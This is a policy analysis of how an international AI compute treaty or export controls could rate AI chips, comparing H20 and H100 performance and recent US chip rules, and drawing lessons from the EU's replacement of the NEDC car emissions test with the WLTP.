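When arithmetic is the limit, as in most training and in prefill, the roofline formula puts the H20 at 15% of the H100's speed. In decode, however, the H20 can be faster. If equal numbers of each chip run Llama 3 70B with 16-bit weights and each user has 4,000 tokens of context, the H20s are faster until nearly 70 users share a batch. With 128,000 tokens per user, they are 19% faster at any batch size, because the chips have to read 43 gigabytes of cache for every user and do at most about 11 operations per byte, while arithmetic doesn't limit the H20 until 37 operations per byte. By this estimate, the 669,000 H20s allowed under a TPP cap could decode long texts as fast as about 800,000 H100s,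 eight times what the cap was supposed to permit.

Measurements on Nvidia's chips support the general point but not the exact figure of 19%. *RPU* (2026) found that an H100 used only 32% of its peak memory bandwidth when several chips decoded together. It reached full bandwidth only when it had more than about a gigabyte to process at once, far more than a typical weight matrix. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model with a single user. The H100 used 27% of its bandwidth, and the L4, a much smaller Nvidia chip, used 79%. The H100's rated bandwidth is eleven times the L4's, but it ran the model less than four times as fast.

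Two chips can even rank in the opposite order from the one the roofline predicts. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) ran a 3-billion-parameter model in 32-bit arithmetic on an H100 and on an L40S, which has less than half the bandwidth. The L40S was faster because the small matrices left much of the larger H100 idle. The H100 was faster only on the last layer, where scoring about 128,000 possible next tokens provided enough work to keep it busy.

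These results suggest that the real decode gap for the H20 could be smaller or larger than 19%. Delays in starting each step affect both chips and would narrow the gap. But the H20 has fewer active arithmetic units to keep busy, which could widen the gap by helping the H20 on small matrices, as it helped the L40S.

### Adding memory to the limits

The government first restricted memory as a separate product. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes the rules as they stood in January 2025, when they covered stacks of high-bandwidth memory that moved more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Memory already packaged with a processor was exempt, so a Chinese company that needed a licence to buy the stacks alone could still buy H20s containing them.

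In April 2025 the government closed that gap with a letter to Nvidia requiring a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. The first AI chip rule, two and a half years earlier, had expressly left out memory traffic.

President Trump then eased the controls, announcing on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD the MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 has the same arithmetic throughput as the H100, and so the same TPP. A rule based on TPP alone would treat the two chips alike, even though the H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth and 76% more memory.

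The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, allowed case-by-case review of applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bureau would normally refuse applications for chips above either limit. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* explains the bandwidth limit by noting that more bandwidth lets developers train larger models, use chips more efficiently and run mixture-of-experts designs.

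Requiring chips to stay below both limits is much stricter than the 2022 rule, which let a designer escape control by cutting only one of the two listed features, whichever was easier to give up.

The bureau apparently set these thresholds to fit existing chips, such as the MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The rule also discourages companies from designing new chips to fit the thresholds. According to its summary, the policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule. A product's exports to China also may not exceed half of its US shipments, so a chip made only for China, as the H20 was, would have a quota of zero. A treaty could similarly give less favourable treatment to chips that only one party uses, although that would also penalise ordinary domestic chips such as Huawei's.

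The rule expresses the 50% limit in total TPP, but it compares exports with US shipments of the same product, so TPP cancels out and counting chips would give the same result. This makes the rule a weak precedent for counting fleets in TPP, because a treaty would have to add up different products, and the choice of unit would then matter a great deal.

### Specifications or timed workloads

According to the 2006 guide, an export-control rating should be easy to work out, independent of software, open to government audit and a single number. Peak performance meets all four requirements, while a timed workload does poorly on the first two. Using peak performance, a government can rate a chip from its design before anyone has written software for it, which would help with Huawei's Ascend chips, for which MLPerf has few results. A state under a cap also could not lower its chips' ratings by running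 slow code, and ratings would not change whenever the software improved.

Specifications still have to be true. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. This works while manufacturers want to impress customers, but under a cap, a manufacturer loyal to its government would have reason to claim less. It could also sell chips with some circuits switched off and switch them on after the count. The 2006 guide covered a harmless version of this problem, in which the maker could raise a computer's speed later for a fee. Its rule was to rate the computer as shipped and recalculate after the upgrade, which requires somebody to report the upgrade.

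The January 2026 rule requires an independent laboratory in the United States to check a sample from each batch and confirm that its TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity don't exceed the stated figures. This is hard to confirm by testing alone, because a chip that reaches a certain speed in a test may be able to go faster. The laboratory would also need either the design documents or very good software, so the rating is independent of software only as long as everyone trusts the manufacturer.

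Peak figures can also rise without much benefit to users. TPP is calculated from whichever number format gives the highest result, so the GB300's TPP rose by half when Nvidia improved only its 4-bit arithmetic. A laboratory that trains in 8 bits gains almost nothing from that change.

The most serious objection is that designers can put performance into whatever the rule leaves out. The incentive to do this comes partly from the threshold in export controls. A chip just below it escapes control, so cutting a chip's rating by 1% can be worth billions of dollars in sales. Under a treaty that counted every chip in proportion to its rating, such a small cut would make little difference. But a state would still get more out of its allowance by choosing chips that are strong in uncounted features, as the comparison with the H20 shows.

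Adding features to a rule helps only until designers find a feature it doesn't cover or limit. The January 2026 rule requires exporters to report memory capacity and link speed but sets no limit on either. Its definitions may leave a larger gap. The rule counts bandwidth to DRAM, the usual kind of working memory, and excludes connections within the same package from link speed. Bandwidth to flash stacks packaged with the processor therefore seems to count as neither, since flash is not DRAM. Under these definitions, the half-flash GPU that Yang, Lee and colleagues simulated would have the same TPP as an ordinary GPU and only half the counted bandwidth, despite its much higher throughput on agent work.

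Limiting several specifications is still better than limiting TPP alone. A treaty could set separate caps on total TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed across a state's whole fleet. If the caps equalled the totals for 100,000 H100s, a state could have 83,000 H20s before it reached the memory capacity cap. Those chips would use only about 12% of its TPP allowance, and it could spend the rest only on chips with very little memory. Such caps are safe but crude, and they favour fleets with the same proportions as the reference chip.

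A treaty could also combine the features into one number. If it used the geometric mean of TPP and memory bandwidth, with equal weights, an H20 would count as 0.42 of an H100, and the treaty would allow 237,000 of them. But to choose the weights, the parties would have to know how much of their chips' work is limited by arithmetic and how much by memory. So a formula based on specifications also needs representative workloads, even if nobody has to run them on every chip.

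The parties could combine the two approaches along the lines of APP. They could time a few chips of each type on reference workloads, work out what share of its peak each type reaches, and apply that share to the specifications of similar chips. They would have to repeat this as software improved. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a critique of controls based on hardware alone, recommends that the US government track how efficiently Chinese laboratories use their chips, and mentions MLPerf as a model for doing so periodically.

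Deciding which chips are similar is difficult. To get the 0.9 weight, a vector processor needed, among other things, at least eight registers that each held at least 64 numbers. If each register had held 63, the same processor would have had a weight of 0.3 and a third of the rating. The parties could avoid such jumps by timing every important design separately and using specifications only for minor chips and new ones that nobody has timed yet.

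## Vehicle emissions test cycles: an international test that had to be replaced

Governments already rate cars on an agreed reference workload. Before selling a new model, a carmaker must run it on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a driving cycle, which sets the speed for each second of the test. When the European Union introduced binding CO2 limits for new cars in 2009, it used the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), whose results matched real driving less and less. In 2017 it began switching to a test that governments had developed together at the United Nations, and it had to convert its limits to the new scale.

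An AI treaty would face harder conditions than the NEDC did. Cars change slowly, so regulators could use the NEDC for more than 15 years after last amending it in the 1990s, while the workloads that AI chips run change within a year or two. The governments involved were not military rivals, and the limits applied to carmakers, not to the states that chose the test. Drivers can check a car's official fuel consumption figure against their fuel receipts and odometer, whereas outsiders can't see what the chips in a data centre are doing.

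### The gap between test and road

The NEDC covers 11 kilometres in 20 minutes. According to *From Laboratory to Road* (2014), by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), the cycle's designers did not originally intend it to measure average fuel use. The ICCT, a research organisation, compared official figures with road data almost every year. A car's CO2 emissions are proportional to the fuel it burns, so fuel records are enough for the comparison.

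*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) combined records for about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. Road emissions exceeded the official values by 8% for cars from 2001 and by 39% for cars from 2017. Earlier editions put the gap at 38% for 2014 cars and 42% for 2016 cars, though the 2019 edition lowered the 2016 figure to about 40%. The table shows a slightly lower estimate, based only on data from a German website where drivers log their fuel use.

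| Year of car | Official CO2 (g/km) | Estimated road CO2 (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2003 | 166 | 181 | 9% |
| 2005 | 163 | 182 | 12% |
| 2007 | 159 | 180 | 13% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2011 | 136 | 168 | 24% |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 37% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

Between 2009 and 2017, official emissions fell by 27 grams per kilometre but road emissions fell by only 9, a third as much. The gap between the two had grown by about one percentage point a year up to 2007, then grew by three a year from 2007 to 2015. The timing suggests that binding limits gave carmakers a stronger reason to tune for the test, and Tietge and colleagues note that the gap tended to jump when a carmaker redesigned a model. The gap stopped growing after 2015. By then carmakers had met the 2015 target and the next one was years away, but they may also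 have run out of ways to lower the test result.

The gap between emissions on the road and in the NEDC test varied more and more from car to car, and it was larger for diesel cars than for petrol cars. If every car had emitted 39% more on the road than in the test, the NEDC would still have compared cars correctly, just as a uniform gap would cancel out of relative chip ratings.

### Why the official figures drifted

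The NEDC's driving pattern was outdated. ICCT (2013) describes it as stylised, with gentler changes of speed than real driving. Laboratories also tested cars with the air conditioning off, even though nearly every new car eventually had it. But the driving pattern seems to have caused only a small part of the gap between test results and real-world fuel use. When laboratories tried the more realistic cycle that later replaced the NEDC, fuel use rose less than they had expected. One reason is that the new cycle is longer, so the extra fuel a cold engine burns at the start is spread over more kilometres.

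Makers gained more from tolerances in the test rules. A laboratory sets the rollers to match how strongly air and tyres slow the car. Makers measured this resistance themselves on a test track, and independent testers got higher values for the same cars. One study cited by Tietge and colleagues attributes more than a third of the gap to these values, and another attributes more than half of it to tolerances in laboratory testing. The rules also let makers start the test with a fully charged battery, so the engine did not have to charge it.

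New technology widened the gap too. Stop/start systems, which switch off the engine when the car is stopped, saved more fuel in the test than on the road, and so did hybrid drives. Makers didn't break any rules by installing them, and drivers did save some fuel. SPEC had the same problem with matrix300, where a legitimate compiler technique sped up the benchmark far more than it did most other programs.

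A more realistic driving cycle would therefore have fixed only part of the problem. Similarly, a treaty could replace an old AI model in its benchmark with a current one and still get misleading ratings if its rules gave submitters too much freedom in how they ran the test.

Volkswagen's fraud relied on a "defeat device", software in its diesel cars that detected laboratory tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. According to Clean Energy Wire (2024), the scandal broke in 2015 after an analysis by the ICCT. The software hid emissions of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, so it does not explain the gap in fuel use. The scandal did not prompt the new test either, because the UN forum had adopted it the year before.

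### How governments made the new test

The replacement is the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) oversaw its development. The dates up to 2013 come mainly from ICCT's account, and GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reproduces the record of the vote.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2007 | The forum sets up a group to plan a common test |
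| December 2009 | Japan, the EU and the United States propose a global regulation |
| 2010 | Members submit driving data and Japan presents a way to build the cycle |
| November 2013 | The forum's working party on pollution and energy adopts the text |
| March 2014 | The forum adopts it by consensus, with China among the parties voting |
| September 2017 | The EU requires the test for new models |
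| September 2018 | The EU requires it for all new cars |

The process took almost ten years from the first meeting to the first legal use, even though EU law had set 2014 as the goal for a more realistic test. A treaty on AI chips could not wait that long, because the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is less than ten years old as of December 2026.

One subgroup built the driving cycle and another wrote the rules for running the test. For the cycle, members collected more than 765,000 kilometres of driving data from the EU and Switzerland, the United States, India, South Korea and Japan. They weighted each region's data by the distance its vehicles travel, then split the recordings into short trips from one stop to the next. A program tried many combinations of these trips and compared them with the whole database on the characteristics that most affect emissions. The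 closest match became the new cycle, which lasts 30 minutes and has four phases, from slow to very fast. Cars with weak engines get cycles without the fastest parts.

The same method could condense months of recorded AI traffic into a short test, but the parties would still have to argue about weights. Weighting by distance driven gives the most influence to the regions that drive most, and the resulting average may not describe any of them well.

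The second subgroup closed many of the gaps in the old rules. It lowered the battery's starting charge to a realistic level and set the test temperature at 23°C instead of allowing anything from 20 to 30°C. It also banned heat-treated tyres and specially prepared brakes, both of which reduce a car's resistance.

Industry took part throughout. *UNECE World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29)*, from the Swiss environment office (FOEN), describes the group as specialists from companies, universities and public authorities. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an expert from the carmakers' association presented the subgroups' draft reports in 2013. But only governments voted on the result, whereas chip makers vote in MLCommons.

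Agreement was also easier because it committed states to little. The UN regulation fixes how to test a car but sets no limit on its emissions. The 1998 agreement behind it, reproduced by the Parliament of Australia (1998), recognises governments' right to keep stricter rules. States that voted against the test could keep their own or adopt an altered version. The United States co-sponsored the proposal but withdrew early and still uses its own cycles. A treaty that adds up different countries' chips could not allow countries to use different tests.

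The new test brought official CO2 values closer to real-world ones. *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) compared it with the NEDC using the German drivers' records. For cars from 2018, the gap between official and real-world values was 30% under the NEDC and about 8% under the new test.

### How the EU converted its limits

EU law set a target of 95 grams per kilometre on the NEDC. A 2014 amendment required the new test to demand the same effort from makers, a principle that Öko-Institut, a German research institute, calls "comparable stringency". The EU therefore used both scales from 2017 to 2020. Makers tested their cars under the WLTP, and a simulation model usually estimated what each car would have scored on the NEDC. The law that set out this method (European Commission, 2017) based compliance during those years on the NEDC values.

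By an ICCT analysis reported in Automotive World, the new values were on average 21% higher for cars of 2018. Multiplying every target by 1.21 would have been simple but unfair, because the ratio differed from car to car. The EU instead converted each maker's target using that maker's own cars of 2020:

new target = old target × (fleet average on the new test / fleet average on the old test)

Suppose a maker had a target of 95 and its cars averaged 100 on the old test and 121 on the new one. Its new target would be 95 × 121/100, or about 115, so it would miss by 5% on either scale. This conversion was much more careful than the US conversion of computer export limits in 2006, which relied on a single processor for each limit. It was also slow, as the Commission issued its decision on the values for the 2021–2024 targets only in September 2022.

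The formula had a weakness because a maker with higher results on the new test in 2020 also got a higher target. Later limits depended on the same starting point. In 2017 the Commission had proposed that makers cut emissions by 15% between 2021 and 2025, so a high 2021 figure would make the cut easier.

In 2018 the Commission's scientists found signs that makers were exploiting this. A maker declares a CO2 value for each car, and an authority supervises a measurement to check it. BVRLA's *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels* reports that in 114 sets of data the declared WLTP values were on average 4.5% above the measured ones. Under the NEDC, makers had typically declared about 4% less than they measured. There was also some evidence that makers set up their cars to burn more fuel in the WLTP test and less in the NEDC test. According to Wheels Within Wales, their methods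 included turning off the stop/start system and starting with a depleted battery. Carmakers denied any manipulation.

*Documents reveal*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, calculates how an inflated starting point could weaken a 15% reduction target. If a car's true result is 100 grams per kilometre, a manipulated test might give 105 and an inflated declaration about 110. A 15% cut from 110 gives 93.5, so the maker would have to reduce true emissions by only 6.5%. The EU later based the starting point on measured values, which removed the benefit of inflated declarations.

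States would have a similar incentive if a treaty used this formula to convert their allowances from one AI workload to another. Each state would want its chips to score high on the new workload when the parties set its allowance, and low when they later counted its chips against that allowance. A state could do this by tuning its software carefully for the first measurement and neglecting it for the next.

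### China's own cycle

China, which had used the NEDC, voted for the WLTP and adopted it for its "China 6" pollution standard (ICCT, 2018). But China was not among the regions that supplied driving data for the new cycle. In June 2017 its representative told the UN forum that China was developing its own cycles and explained why it needed to replace the NEDC (GlobalAutoRegs, 2017).

Like the UN group, the China Automotive Technology & Research Center collected recordings of driving, in this case from China, weighted them and assembled a cycle. The government made this China Light-duty Vehicle Test Cycle (CLTC) a national standard in 2019. *Development of China Light-Duty Vehicle Test Cycle* describes it as slow, with much idling and frequent changes of speed. Its average speed is about 29 kilometres per hour, compared with 46.5 in the WLTP.

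The Chinese cycle may well suit Chinese roads better. *Research on the Test and Evaluation Method of Fuel Consumption* (2020) compared test results for 20 vehicles with drivers' own figures and found a difference of around 6%. The sample is small, but the difference is less than the gap the EU now finds between WLTP results and driving on European roads.

China also uses the cycle to rate the range of electric cars. Air resistance rises with the square of speed, so a slow cycle drains the battery less per kilometre. Electric cars also recover some energy each time they brake. The BYD Seal, a Chinese electric saloon, has a rated range of 570 kilometres in Europe and 700 in China, 23% more, with the same size of battery. Both figures could be realistic for local drivers. But EVKX's *How CLTC EV Range Is Calculated* warns that the Chinese figure can differ substantially from motorway range.

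A national test can therefore be representative of driving in its own country and still be useless for a count that countries share. The same could happen with the AI benchmarks that China's standards bodies are preparing.

### Checking the test against use

Since 2021, new cars in the EU have had to carry a meter that records their fuel use and distance travelled. Garages and inspectors read the meters, some cars send the data wirelessly, and the European Environment Agency publishes the results. This lets the EU compare a car's official fuel consumption with its actual consumption without relying on volunteers.

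Díaz and colleagues analysed readings from about 8 million cars. For ordinary cars and hybrids that don't plug in, the gap between official and on-road emissions rose from 18% for cars registered in 2021 to 19% for those registered in 2023. It varied by brand, from 9% for Toyota to 26% for Renault and Fiat. If a Toyota and a Renault had the same official value and each had its brand's average gap, the Renault would emit about 16% more on the road.

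Even estimates based on metered data differ. The Commission's first report put the gap for 2021 petrol cars at 23.7%, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*, while Díaz and colleagues found 17.8% for the same year. Differences in sample and calculation method probably explain this. The German drivers' records show a gap of only 11–12% for 2021–2023, perhaps because they include few company cars, which people tend to drive faster.

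Makers must also show that the meters are accurate, both when they apply for approval and during production. Fully electric cars, the fastest-changing part of the market, don't yet have to report their energy use, so the EU has the least metered data on them. In the Netherlands, the research institute TNO (2025) found that the gap for electric cars was growing too, largely because the cars have become heavier.

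The worst results are for plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or on fuel. Their official value combines a test in each mode, weighted by the "utility factor", the share of distance that regulators assume people drive on electricity. Suppose a car emits nothing on its battery and 150 grams per kilometre on its engine. With an assumed electric share of 80%, its official value is 30 grams per kilometre. If its owners rarely charge it and the true share is 20%, it emits 120 grams, four times as much. The wrong weights can make the rating far off even when both tests are accurate. A chip rating that combined prefill and decode in the wrong proportions would have the same flaw.

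Real plug-in hybrids show a growing gap of about this size. Díaz and colleagues found that cars from 2021 emitted 265% more than their official values, and cars from 2023 401% more. The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* reports Transport & Environment's figures for cars from 2024, which averaged 145 grams per kilometre on the road compared with an official 24.

The Commission had planned to correct the utility factor on 29 November 2026. The day before, it proposed waiting until January 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres, according to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026). Member states or the European Parliament could still object. Carmakers had wanted the correction cancelled, and Volkswagen and others had been asking for more flexible targets as Chinese competitors gained ground.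 The Commission intends to update the factor regularly from road data starting in 2030. Meter data had revealed the error, but correcting it still required a political decision, which gave carmakers a chance to delay it.

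## How a treaty could detect an outdated workload and replace it

EU regulators can check official fuel consumption figures against meters in millions of cars, but no comparable record exists of the workloads that the world's AI accelerators run. The parties to a treaty would have to assemble one from a single company's published figures, traffic on a few public services, and whatever they were willing to show each other.

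### What accelerators run

Google has published a rare long record of how its TPU use was divided among types of model. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) gives each type's share at four dates. In the table, MLPs are simple neural networks, which Google groups with recommendation models. RNNs read a sequence one item at a time, and CNNs mainly process images.

| Model type | July 2016 (inference) | April 2019 (training and inference) | February 2020 (inference) | October 2022 (training) |
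|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLPs and recommendation models | 61% | 27% | 25% | 24% |
| RNNs | 29% | 21% | 29% | 2% |
| CNNs | 5% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Transformers | none listed | 21% | 28% | 57% |

The columns cover different TPU generations and kinds of work, so part of the fall in RNNs after 2020 may come from the switch from inference to training. The 2016 and 2020 columns both cover inference, and transformers and CNNs together gained 41 percentage points between them. Large language models then rose to 31% of the training work within about two years of the GPT-3 paper. Jouppi and colleagues note that a new AI supercomputer takes at least two years to get from design to use, which is long enough for the workload to change greatly. A state might therefore order chips under one set of reference workloads and install them under another.

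Such changes affect ratings. TPU v4 ran most of Google's applications 1.5 to 2 times as fast as TPU v3, but it ran one RNN 3.3 times as fast because that model benefited unusually from TPU v4's large on-chip memory. A treaty that still used this RNN as its reference workload in 2022 would have overrated TPU v4 relative to TPU v3 by at least 65% for most of Google's other applications.

A benchmark can test the right type of model and still be unrepresentative. Recommendation models took up about a quarter of Google's TPU use, and MLPerf had a recommendation test. But MLPerf's model had fewer than 2 million weights, while one of Google's had 137 million, not counting the lookup tables that such models use. MLPerf's model did so little work per step that fixed delays kept the test from scaling usefully even to 128 chips, while Google's models scaled to 1,024. Google also released a new version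 of its model about every six weeks.

Google has published less about model types for more recent years. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025) shows that jobs using very large numbers of TPUs made up a growing share of the company's internal work within a single year. This shift would make the links between chips more important to a rating.

The best public record of inference is the data released with *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026). It covers all 6.1 billion requests made from April 2025 to April 2026 to a platform that hosts mostly open models. The paper calls the platform CompanyX, but it is apparently Chutes, where two of the paper's authors work. The average request had about 5,850 input tokens and 410 output tokens. Over the year, the median output fell from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100, while the median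 input stayed in the thousands. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 dominated at first, but newer models then took part of their traffic and the rest spread across many smaller models.

For ratings, cache reuse probably matters more than the shorter answers. The hypothetical chip A processes input at 1,000 TFLOP/s and writes output for 50 users at 150, while chip B manages 300 and 200. If the chips process all the input of an average request from scratch, B counts as 0.40 of A. Cutting the answers to a quarter of their length lowers that to 0.33. With answers at their original length but 90% of the input already in the cache, B counts as 0.83. The platform recorded cache reuse only in the last two months, so its data can't show how reuse changed over the year. In those two months, most requests reused either almost none or almost all of their input, so a test in which every request reused half would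 resemble few real requests.

Quilici and colleagues report that long agent sessions now dominate production inference, and that OpenAI's business customers spent more on agents than on ChatGPT from April 2026. The median request in their recordings is about 24 times as long as the average on Chutes. Both figures can be right, since Chutes also serves people who chat and role-play, and the Chutes data end in April 2026. *FineServe* (2026), which uses data from a commercial model marketplace, also finds that request patterns differ by model design, model size and task.

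Researchers often test new systems on much older traffic. *FleetOpt* (March 2026) uses a Microsoft Azure trace from 2023 with an average of 1,588 tokens per request. It also uses an artificial "agent-heavy" trace, but 99% of the requests in that trace have at most 32,768 tokens, less than a quarter of the median in AgentX. Part of the problem is that most public traces record chat, simple requests or code completion, and leave out the growing context and pauses for tool calls of coding agents (*TraceLab*, 2026).

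### What the laboratories do not publish

The leading laboratories do not fully disclose how they divide their chips among training, experiments and inference. Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026 gave some new information. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that computing cost the company $5.6 billion in the second quarter, and that it uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, want the US securities regulator to require more disclosure, including what Anthropic pays each of its cloud suppliers. Those spending figures would still not show which workloads the chips ran.

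Anthropic also has software that assigns work to different types of chip. If it gives each type the work that type does best, a workload that represents the whole fleet may not represent what any one type does. An owner of both invented chips could use B only for decode, where one B is worth 1.33 As, even though B's rating on the average mix would be far below 1.

Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. If training and research were all compute-bound, inference were all memory-bound, and spending were proportional to time on chip A, B would count as 0.40 of A. If the shares were reversed, with 69% of the time on inference, B would count as 0.64 of A. A treaty that relied on an old or mistaken split could be wrong by that much.

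Epoch AI also finds that the final training runs that produce released models used only a small fraction of research and development compute at OpenAI and at MiniMax, a Chinese laboratory. The share at MiniMax was about 12%, excluding its video models. Most of the rest presumably went to experiments, which may use smaller models and fewer chips. A test modelled on a full-scale training run could therefore represent only a small part of a laboratory's research.

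### Measuring drift

Parties that could observe samples of real work could compare them with the reference workloads on the features that affect a rating.

| Feature | What to record | What a change would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per byte | Arithmetic done for each byte fetched from memory | A rise favours chips with high peak performance |
| Communication share | Share of running time spent waiting for other chips | A rise favours chips with fast links |
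| Memory footprint | Most memory in use at once, including the KV cache | A rise favours chips with large memories |
| Number format | Share of the arithmetic done in 4, 8 or 16 bits | A shift to fewer bits favours chips with circuits for them |

MLCommons' Chakra project could supply much of this information. A Chakra trace records each chip's operations, its messages to and from other chips, its memory use, and which steps have to wait for which. The trace leaves out the model's weights, the data and the source code, according to MLCommons' *Chakra Comes of Age* (2026). The project already has broad support, and *MLCommons Chakra* (Sridharan, Badea and colleagues, 2026) lists Nvidia, AMD and Meta among its contributors. Collecting traces at scale also seems practical, since Meta (2023) reported recording them every day on its production servers.

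Engineers can replay a trace on other chips with random numbers in place of the real data. But Coutinho warns in *MLCommons Chakra* that a trace recorded on a real system is specific to that system's network and to how its engineers divided the model among chips. If inspectors replayed a trace from an Nvidia rack on Huawei's Ascends, the Ascends would have to divide the work as the Nvidia chips did, which could make them look slower than they are. Software can also generate a trace from a model's code before anyone runs it. Such a trace avoids this problem but isn't evidence that anyone runs the model.

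Coutinho also lists fuller support for inference, including operations on the KV cache, as future work. Chakra is therefore still weakest on inference, the part of the workload that has changed most. The first traces in its public library include GPT-3, which MLPerf Training has already dropped.

Secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle. Even without weights, a trace records the sizes of the tables of numbers that go into and out of each operation, and these would reveal much of a secret model's design. MLCommons' *Chakra Working Group* mentions plans to generate artificial traces that disguise the original work. Someone with access to the original would then have to check that the disguised version loads a chip in the same way.

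Even so, the parties to a treaty would do well to keep the traces, not just a few figures calculated from them. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) keeps a shared pool of traces so that researchers can later calculate measures that nobody chose before the run. If a new chip design made some neglected feature important, the parties could use the old traces to see how that feature had changed.

Computer architects have long compared workloads by their features, mainly to find redundant programs in SPEC suites. Li, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *SPEC CPU2026*, measured 19 properties of each program on nine machines, giving 171 numbers per program. They put the numbers on a common scale, merged correlated ones into a few components, and grouped programs with similar components. Four or five programs from each of the suite's four parts preserved 96.4–99.9% of that part's behaviour.

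The same distances show whether a suite covers a new kind of work. Li and colleagues tested four agent programs, counting only the work done on the ordinary processor and not the language model. The agents were 0.9 to 1.6 from the nearest SPEC program. SPEC's own programs are typically 1.0 from their nearest neighbour, so the suite covered the agents fairly well. MLPerf's programs were at least 3 from any SPEC program. Adding a matrix multiplication program similar to the old matrix300 to SPEC closed only 9% of the gap to MLPerf, because it resembled some of MLPerf's tests but not those for recommendation or graphs. Adding one coding agent to an outdated treaty suite could similarly leave most of the gap.

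*SPEC CPU2026 Under the Microscope* (2026) notes that most studies using these methods reduce each program to one value per property. For a language model, a single average of operations per byte would combine prefill and decode into a value that matches neither phase. *Characterizing and Subsetting Big Data Workloads* (2014) says that the choice of programs may also depend on the analyst's point of view. An architect wants to know why a program is slow, whereas a treaty only requires the performance ratio between chips, which may be the same for two very different workloads.

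*BenchmarkAnything* (2026) comes closer to what a treaty needs because it groups programs by how their speed changes from one processor configuration to another. Ranking the configurations with eight programs chosen this way gave almost the same order as using all 272, with a rank correlation of 0.989 (1 would mean an identical order).

The right order is not enough for a treaty, though. Suppose a rival chip has a rating of 60 against the reference chip's 100, but runs recent work at 90% of the reference chip's speed. The order is correct and the rank correlation is a perfect 1, yet the rating is far too low. A better measure compares ratios:

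error for two chips = ratio of their speeds on recent work / ratio of their ratings

Here the error is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. The parties could time every important chip on a sample of recent traces and revise the suite if the error for any pair of chips fell outside an agreed margin, such as 10% either way. The margin would have to be larger than the random variation between runs. The sample should also cover several months, because Nixon and colleagues found large changes over the year as well as daily and weekly cycles.

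### When to revise

The simplest trigger for replacing the suite is a date. If the treaty required a new suite every two years, no party would have to accuse another, and engineers could plan ahead. But workloads don't change on schedule. Quilici and colleagues date the rapid growth of agent sessions from November 2025, and found that they dominated production traffic by August 2026. A two-year cycle that began in January 2025 would have kept the old suite in force until January 2027. MLPerf's language model tests lasted from one to five years, so any fixed interval would have been wrong for some of them. An unnecessary revision would also make engineers time every chip again and give the parties another chance to quarrel.

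The parties could instead revise the suite when the error measure above shows that it no longer predicts how chips compare. This ties revision to the suite's accuracy, but the parties themselves would supply the evidence. A state with underrated chips gains from an outdated suite, so it might submit only traces that resemble the old tests, or claim that the rest are secret. It could also buy chips whose rating error stays just inside the margin, and keep a 9% advantage for years. The error can also exceed the margin when the work hasn't changed, because a new chip with unusual proportions may expose a weakness that the suite always had.

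A third option is to revise the workload at a party's request. Laboratories are the first to know when their work changes, so a request could come before any measurement detected the change. But a state would ask only when it expected to gain. A state with underrated chips would stay silent, while the other side would ask as soon as it suspected the chips were underrated. Most requests would fail if either side could veto them, but without a veto the requests might never stop.

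Combining the three looks better than using any one alone. The parties could measure the error on the same date every year. A request could bring the measurement forward, but the suite would change only if the error were large enough. If a state failed to supply usable traces two years in a row, the suite would change anyway, so that withholding data would not keep the old suite in place. No existing treaty works this way, and someone would still need to be able to check that the traces were typical.

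A replacement would also have to be ready in time. MLCommons' timetable for a training test is about 32 weeks, so a treaty body that started only after finding an error would lose most of a year. To avoid this delay, the body could keep a few candidate tests in reserve and time all important chips on them every year without counting the results. When an old test failed, the parties could then switch to one that already had ratings.

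### Why no conversion factor preserves the balance

A treaty that replaces a workload must also decide how to connect the old scale to the new one. Suppose the reference chip scores 100 on both suites, and a rival chip scores 60 on the old suite and 90 on the new. State X owns 100,000 reference chips and state Y owns 166,667 of the rival chips. On the old suite, each fleet totals about 10 million points, which is the cap.

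| Scale | Reference chip | Rival chip | X's fleet (million points) | Y's fleet (million points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old suite | 100 | 60 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| New suite, unchanged | 100 | 90 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| New suite × 0.82 | 82 | 73 | 8.2 | 12.2 |
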